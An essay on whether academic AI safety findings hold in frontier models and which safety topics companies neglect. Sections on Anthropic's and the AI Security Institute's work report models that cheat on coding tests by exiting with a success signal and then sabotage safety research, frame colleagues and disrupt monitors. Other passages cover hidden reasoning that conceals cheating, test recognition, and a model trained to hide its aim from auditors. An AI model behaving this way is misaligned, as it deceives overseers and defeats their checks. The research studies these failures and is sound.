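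Accurate reconstruction isn't enough either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that an infinitely long list could reproduce every internal state perfectly by giving each its own entry, but would explain nothing. So OpenAI also checked whether the patterns matched concepts the researchers expected to find, and whether removing a single pattern affected only a few of the model's predictions. Longer lists generally did better on these measures.

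The most serious doubts about sparse autoencoders came from comparing them with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect concepts in a model's internal activity, including when examples were scarce or badly labelled. The usual alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on that activity. The autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve performance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in March 2025 and moved staff to other work.

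Most of the researchers behind that comparison were at MIT, and they used open models far smaller than GPT-4. The companies had shown that sparse autoencoders could be built for very large models, but an experiment small enough for a university to run raised the question of whether they were worth building. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, published after these criticisms, suggests part of the answer. Sparse autoencoders can help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept.

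### A "workspace" inside Claude

Some findings at first seem to apply only to frontier models. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models maintain a small set of concepts that they can talk about and reason with, while most of their processing happens separately. The researchers compared this to the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory about which of the brain's contents a person can report and use. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

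A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how a small change to *h* at a given layer alters the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, they then calculated

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*,

where *W* is the table the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word. The words with the highest scores are those the model is inclined to say at some point, even if it never does. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

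When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. They replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials. The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens could detect, typically 6–7% of the total variation, and the rest. Swapping the detectable part worked in 59% of trials, and swapping the rest worked in 5%. According to Anthropic, Claude could still hold a normal conversation when researchers blocked its workspace, but it lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

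Outsiders have partly reproduced these results. Anthropic invited a researcher who works on Google's Gemini to write *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* and shared a draft of its paper in advance. The reviewer and two research fellows from MATS repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

| Experiment | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B |
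|---|---|---|
| Exchange the concept the model is about to name | New word among the five likeliest in 88% of trials | Weak but positive effect |
| Ask the model to think of something while copying unrelated text | The concept often appears in the lens, usually more so in larger models | Moderate success |
| Exchange an intermediate step in a question about facts | Changes the final answer | Some effect, but exchanging the answer itself worked better |
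| Find and change a planned rhyme | Worked | Failed |
| Find the steps of a calculation, in order | Worked | Failed |

The question about facts shows how hard a partial replication is to interpret. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". In Claude's middle layers, swapping "France" changed the answer more than swapping "Paris" did, which suggests that "France" was a step in the reasoning. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so the model may represent the two words in similar ways. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to reveal the step, and says the failures with poetry and arithmetic may come from the experimenters' errors or from Qwen's weaker abilities. The reviewer still found the paper's main claims convincing.

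Other groups have had mixed results with open models. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looked for a strength at which exchanging concepts would raise the probability of the new word by at least five percentage points. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the rise never reached half a point. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), researchers had also modified the lens by November to work better in early layers and to recognise concepts that take more than one word.

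An ordinary university group can afford this research. The replication on Qwen used 25 short texts and needed about 128,000 small calculations (25 for each of the 5,120 numbers in *h*). A rougher version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight GPUs. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, offers ready-made lenses for open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and one person's version, *JLence*, runs on a Mac for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

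A university could have invented the J-lens on an open model, but the weak effects in Qwen might not have persuaded anyone that the discovery was important. Open models can also yield discoveries of their own. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases, and the reviewer's team noticed that phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Suppressing these phrases made the model more likely to miss a pun. This finding is preliminary, and nobody has tested it in Claude.

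Outsiders can't use an open model to check what the lens shows about Claude's conduct. During safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's workspace, a sign that it recognised the test. Removing these concepts could bring out harmful behaviour that Claude had not otherwise shown. The reviewer points out a less interesting explanation, which is that removing the concepts may simply stop Claude from writing such words and so change what it does next. Testing that explanation requires access to Claude.

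### Misbehaviour learned in a company's training

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported a form of emergent misalignment that came from the company's own training environments. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that allowed these tricks. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated situations and sometimes sabotaged safety research.

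Britain's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open tools in March 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. Some models learned about the tricks from a prompt that also told them not to cheat, and others from about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts. The researchers reproduced the cheating easily but had difficulty reproducing broad misalignment. The table lists some of the most misaligned models.

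| Model and how it learned the tricks | Misaligned answers, average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, from the prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, from the prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, from the prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, from documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, from documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
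| Olmo 32B, from documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, from documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The highest score, an average of 12.8% for the first Olmo 7B run, comes mostly from the framing test. Without that test, the average falls to 2.4%. The two runs of that model differed only in their random starting conditions, yet their framing rates were 65% and 39%, so a single run would have been a poor basis for any claim about model size.

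Extrapolating from model size can be misleading. Before any reinforcement learning, training on the documents made the larger model in each family more misaligned but had no significant effect on the smaller one. That trend would predict a clear effect in Claude, which is probably larger than all four models, but Anthropic had found none. The difference may be due to Claude's other training, the documents or the tests. Golechha and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they didn't have Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training.

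They did find something MacDiarmid and colleagues had not described. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point during reinforcement learning. With a strong penalty, Olmo 32B still cheated, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. If this also happens in company training, people who monitor a model's reasoning could miss the cheating. A company would have to check whether it happens in its own training runs.

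Companies can make such checks easier by recreating their internal experiments on open models. In December 2025, Anthropic did this with a model it had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system while hiding that aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released the open version and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so outsiders can test whether their methods uncover the hidden aim. Success would be only partial evidence. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* warns that training a model to have one odd trait can distort its internals, for example by making it think about that subject all the time, and that the trait may then be easier to find than a fault that arises naturally.

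### Four months behind

The best open-weight models are close behind closed ones in general ability. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months in its previous estimate. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and measures the time since the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. If the open model instead had to score strictly higher than every closed model available on that date, the lag would be six months.

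The average difference between open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6, three days before GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

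Academics often work much further behind the frontier than this. Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, which would take up roughly 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, too large for four H100s, which hold 320. The largest model in the British experiment, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 140.8, about 17 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released the month the results appeared. The typical academic project on large models also takes about four months, so even the best open model available at the start may be eight months behind by the time researchers publish.

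Universities can still use models that are a few months behind the frontier to study problems that arise from general ability, such as how agents handle long tasks, whether models detect that they are being tested, or how internal representations change as models improve. A four-month lag matters little if a finding holds across many model sizes and developers.

But two models with the same score may have learned in different ways. Researchers can't tell from the score which tasks a company used for reinforcement learning, how it rewarded the model, or what it did to make the model refuse harmful requests. A downloaded model also lacks the filters, monitoring and account checks around a commercial product. Attacks that work on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, but success against the model alone doesn't show that an attacker would get past these defences. Even if open models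 became almost as capable, a university would need access to the company's system or training records to study these differences.

### What a fair test would look like

In a fair test, researchers would first measure an effect in several models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data in the same way, and then in another family. Before anyone tested a frontier model, they would publish the result they expected and the result that would prove them wrong. In an invented example, an effect appears in 4% of answers from a model trained with 10²² FLOP, 8% at 10²³ and 12% at 10²⁴. If the trend continued, the rate in a frontier model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be 20%. A rate of 2% would mean something other than compute mattered more, most likely the training method.

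Researchers should use the same tests and controls for every model as far as possible. Golechha and colleagues had to change some of Anthropic's grading rules because they suited Claude better than smaller models, which makes their results harder to compare with Anthropic's. They also compared their models with others trained in the same way but unable to cheat. This control was valuable because one of those models also became slightly more misaligned. Questions should also be about equally hard for each model, or a failure to replicate may only show that the task was too easy or too hard for one of them.

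The test must be large enough to detect the effect. If 5% of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 30 answers will include no misaligned ones about 21% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a sample of 100. Researchers also need several training runs, given how much the two runs of Olmo 7B differed.

Outsiders can sometimes carry out the final step through a company's fine-tuning service, as Betley and colleagues did. Otherwise the company or an embedded evaluator has to do it and commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. The company could keep its weights and training data private and release only the effect size, the number of trials and a description of any differences in training.

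A series of such tests could also estimate the fraction of findings that hold in frontier models, on which the case for university foundations depends. Suppose researchers chose 50 published findings at random and 30 of them held. The estimate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points, which is well above the one-tenth that the university needed in the worked example. Separate estimates for training methods, internal mechanisms and misbehaviour would be more useful, because a student choosing a thesis topic could see which kinds of result are likely to hold beyond the model they came from.

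## Which safety research companies leave undone

A finding that holds in frontier models adds little if a company has already made it and acted on it. Universities therefore also need to know which safety problems companies aren't working on. Nobody outside the companies can see all their research, so most of the evidence comes from counting the papers they publish.

### Five companies and six universities

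The broadest comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so the researchers also gathered papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

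The study first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "testing", which removed about half the papers. A language model then judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, and 1,178 passed. The model sorted these into eight categories: alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, privacy and security, ethics and bias, policy, AI agents, and risks after release. Each paper could go in only one category, even if it used interpretability to study bias. The write-up names three different OpenAI models in different places as the one that did the sorting, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess which to use.

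Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. The table gives the totals after this adjustment.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations of those papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
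| Papers on safety and reliability | 438 (12%) | 255 (17%) |
| Papers on high-stakes uses and risks | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

The companies published less than the universities but were cited far more. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias.

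The last row of the table comes from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, so its percentages are not shares of safety research. The search covered eight subjects.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on people, including flattery | 16 | 6 |
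| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Overall, the universities published 2.3 papers for each company paper, but on medicine and misinformation they published about six. Companies compared best with the universities on accuracy, which customers notice. Accuracy was the subject of 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers.

Only 6% of the universities' papers were on these subjects, compared with 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues present the 4% as evidence that companies severely neglect these subjects, but if the companies had matched the universities' share, they would have published about 26 more papers in just over five years. Commercial motives can't explain the universities' low share, because universities have no products to protect. Lack of access to usage data can explain only part of it, since many universities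 have hospitals where they can study medical uses.

The keyword search is also crude. For medicine, it used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have included a paper on summarising hospital records and could have missed one about patients. The language model classed only 26% of the medical papers as safety research, so safety work on these subjects may be even scarcer than the percentages suggest, unless the search missed a lot of it.

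### Why citation counts point both ways

Universities look much stronger in Stanford HAI's figures for AI research as a whole. In 2024, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%. Among each year's 100 most-cited publications, the number produced solely by industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

The results differ partly because Stanford HAI counts everything from robotics to computer vision. Only about 34,000 of the 258,000 publications in 2024 concerned generative AI, where the companies concentrate their efforts. Stanford HAI also includes every institution in its database, whereas Strauss and colleagues compare a few leading companies with a few leading universities. The world's universities publish so much that they can supply most of the top 100 even if the average academic paper gets few citations.

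The two studies also count joint papers differently. If two Google researchers and two Stanford professors write a paper together, Strauss and colleagues credit half of it to industry and half to academia. Stanford HAI counts it as a collaboration and adds it to neither total. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, but industry as a whole was credited with only six, so at least one of Google's must have been a joint paper.

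Neither study can count citations to work that a company does not publish. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they think the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. OpenAlex also omits papers that appear only on a company's website, and Strauss and colleagues missed OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total by almost three-quarters.

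It can be true both that a few companies write many of the most influential papers on generative AI and that universities write most AI papers, including most of the highly cited ones. But citations are a poor way to identify research that nobody is doing.

### What company safety teams publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for gaps more directly in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by hand into 11 approaches and used a language model to check the results. Four approaches accounted for 69 of the papers: better use of human feedback (31), interpretability (19), robustness (10) and tests for dangerous abilities (9).

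They knew that companies might do other research without publishing it, so they asked whether work on each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. From this, they expected companies to keep doing little research on three of the approaches.

Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. They thought companies might fear that this work would alarm the public, encourage regulation or be used in court as evidence that they had known of a danger. There were no papers on multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when AI systems interact. If two companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be hard to decide which company is responsible, so neither has much reason to prevent it. Two papers covered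 safety by design, which means building AI on principles that make safety easier to prove. This could require abandoning the methods behind current products.

The forecast about model organisms has not held up. Anthropic went on to train models that hid an aim from auditors or learned to cheat at programming tests, and published the results. Delaney and colleagues had acknowledged that Anthropic pioneered this approach and might continue with it. Their forecast was more accurate for control, the effort to prevent harm from a model even if it has unwanted aims. Companies had published no papers on control by July 2024, but Delaney and colleagues expected more work from them, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI had a system for monitoring its agents that outsiders could test. A doctoral student who chose either topic in 2024 because companies were ignoring it would have been competing with them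 before graduating.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety was partly due to how the search was done. Google DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, a set of tests of cooperation among groups of agents, and had a team working on game theory. The search missed such work because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to it, or the title lacked the search terms. Strauss and colleagues also found little company research on agents, but they reused the earlier study's collection of OpenAI and Anthropic papers, so the two results aren't fully independent.

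### Newer counts from conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. The share on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,300. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% used automated metrics, such as a program's score for a model's answers. The study doesn't separate company papers from university papers.

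Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This gap partly reflects Silva's definitions. Silva defined ethics as research on the harm AI causes to people and groups, and safety as research on risks from highly capable systems, so a paper on a hospital program that neglects Black patients would count as ethics. The definitions explain less of the reliance on automated metrics, because researchers can also involve people in studies of misuse or loss of control.

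Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched in particular for work on deskilling (losing a skill by relying on AI) and addiction to AI systems. Among about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on harm to thinking or mental health, of which two concerned addiction and none deskilling. Companies also gave these harms little attention in the technical documents they published about seven families of models between 2022 and 2025.

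Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons, though they say the list rests largely on their own perception. Regulation has pushed companies towards other risks, and no company profits from persuading people to use its product less. The harm builds up over many conversations, so testers can't spot it in a single answer. Easier subjects produce papers sooner, and academics tend to follow industry's choice of topics. If the list is right, the last three reasons also hold back universities.

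Chalkidis and Søgaard found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the total. That is nearly twice the share Silva found for the same year, even though many of the conferences were the same. The difference probably arises because Chalkidis and Søgaard treat hate speech and factual errors as safety subjects, and Silva mostly doesn't.

### How much academic research helps by accident

Most of these studies classify each paper as either safety research or something else. An estimate posted on an online forum in about 2020 also considered research that helps with safety without aiming to. Its author suspected that AI safety was less neglected than its supporters claimed, because so many academics worked on related problems. "Safety" here meant ensuring that extremely advanced AI systems act in line with human goals.

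The author estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and calculated the relevant part of their research as

relevant share = (*C* × *O* × *L*) + (*S* × *L*).

*C* is the share of research that makes AI more capable, and *S* is the share that makes current systems safer. *O* is the share of capability research that also makes current systems safer, and *L* is the share of work on current systems that will help with much more advanced ones. The author assumed that such research was worth 80% less than research aimed directly at the problem.

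With invented values of 90% for *C*, 5% for *S* and 10% each for *O* and *L*, the relevant share is (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 1.4%. Out of 90,000 academics, that is 1,260 people, equivalent to 252 specialists after the 80% discount. A survey of specialist research in 2019 listed about 110 researchers, so academia's accidental contribution would have been more than twice theirs.

Other people on the forum disputed the discount. One critic argued that the core problems need focused attention, and that research done for other reasons probably wouldn't help much with some of them. He or she thought the specialists had done about 70% of the valuable work. With 110 specialists and the same invented shares, the academics would be equivalent to only 47 specialists, a discount of about 96%. Another participant wouldn't have been too surprised by a discount of 98%, which would make the 1,260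 academics equivalent to 25 specialists. One participant, however, expected people with academic freedom to make progress on hard mathematical and philosophical questions by chance.

The answer depends almost entirely on the discount, which nobody in the discussion had measured. The author was confident that academia contributed something notable but unsure how much, and wanted to replace the headcount with some measure of productivity. The dispute has since become less important, because the number of safety papers has grown and far more researchers now work on safety directly. It is still a useful warning against treating everything outside the safety category as irrelevant.

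### When few papers mean neglect

A shortage of company papers on a subject is good evidence of neglect only if the companies aren't working on it privately and it deserves more attention than it gets. For several apparent gaps, one of these conditions doesn't hold.

Companies do some safety work that they publish few papers about, and content filtering is the clearest example. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, yet filters like Anthropic's protect products in daily use. Company papers on bias are also scarce, but Chalkidis and Søgaard found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern in companies' technical documents since the first chatbots. The documents show that companies consider these problems, but not how well they deal with them.

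Counts of published papers are least reliable for security, because publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it. Delaney and colleagues say some robustness research is safer unpublished for this reason, whereas publishing interpretability research raises fewer such problems. They also expect companies to keep some work on honest AI private, since a model that invents fewer facts is a better product.

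Firms that use AI do unpublished safety work too. One participant in the forum discussion was introducing AI systems into hospital radiology clinics. Their team had to build extra models to check that each scan showed the right part of the body, in the right position, before another model analysed it. These checks may prevent misdiagnoses.

Copyright has had only five papers in five years, but it isn't an important safety subject. The main dispute is over what companies may legally copy, and courts will settle that. A neglected subject also matters less if another can replace it. For example, researchers with two promising ways to supervise an advanced model may need only one. But a model needs both acceptable aims and resistance to attack, so success with one can't compensate for neglect of the other.

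### The gaps that remain

The strongest case that companies neglect a topic concerns slow effects on users, such as lost skills and emotional dependence. Companies haven't ignored these effects entirely. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial of how using ChatGPT affected loneliness and dependence in nearly 1,000 people. In January 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help did worse on a quiz than those who learned it without. Researchers in psychology and education also study these effects, but a count of papers at AI conferences wouldn't include their work.

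A study lasting a few weeks is too short to show whether a doctor who uses AI loses the ability to read a scan, or whether a student who uses it never learns to write. A company's logs don't include people who avoid its product, so they provide no comparison group. If AI does erode skills, the remedy may be to use it less, which few companies will want to recommend. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, so even a small average loss of skill could matter. A university could follow trainee doctors or schoolchildren for several years, and it wouldn't need access to any company's model to do so.

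Companies also leave a gap in research on harm to people who aren't their customers. They do study uses they hope to sell. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits in which some clinicians had an AI tool to check their decisions. But a woman whose job application is rejected by an employer's software may never have used the AI model behind it. The developer may not know she exists, and the employer has little reason to publish its mistakes. Silva notes that most frontier developers' safety frameworks set no threshold for discrimination that would oblige the company to act, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory harm. Universities already do much of the research on bias, so the main shortage is of studies in real workplaces.

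AI companies leave a gap in multi-agent safety research where the agents belong to different companies. A developer has less reason to study how its agents interact with a rival's than how they interact with one another, and joint tests might raise concerns under competition law. The possible harms include price-fixing and accidents. Delaney and colleagues point to signs that simple pricing programs have already colluded over fuel prices, and to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs helped to briefly wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market. A university group can buy access to several companies' models and have them trade with one another, so it can start without the companies' cooperation.

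Safety by design passes only the first test. Companies are unlikely to be doing much of it in secret, because it would not improve the products they sell now. It is less clear whether it deserves more work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long promoted one branch of it, moved away from that work because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, by contrast, committed £59 million to another branch, mathematical guarantees of safety. That is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project's fund. Universities may therefore be able to get funding for work on such guarantees, though the problems of size and specification remain.
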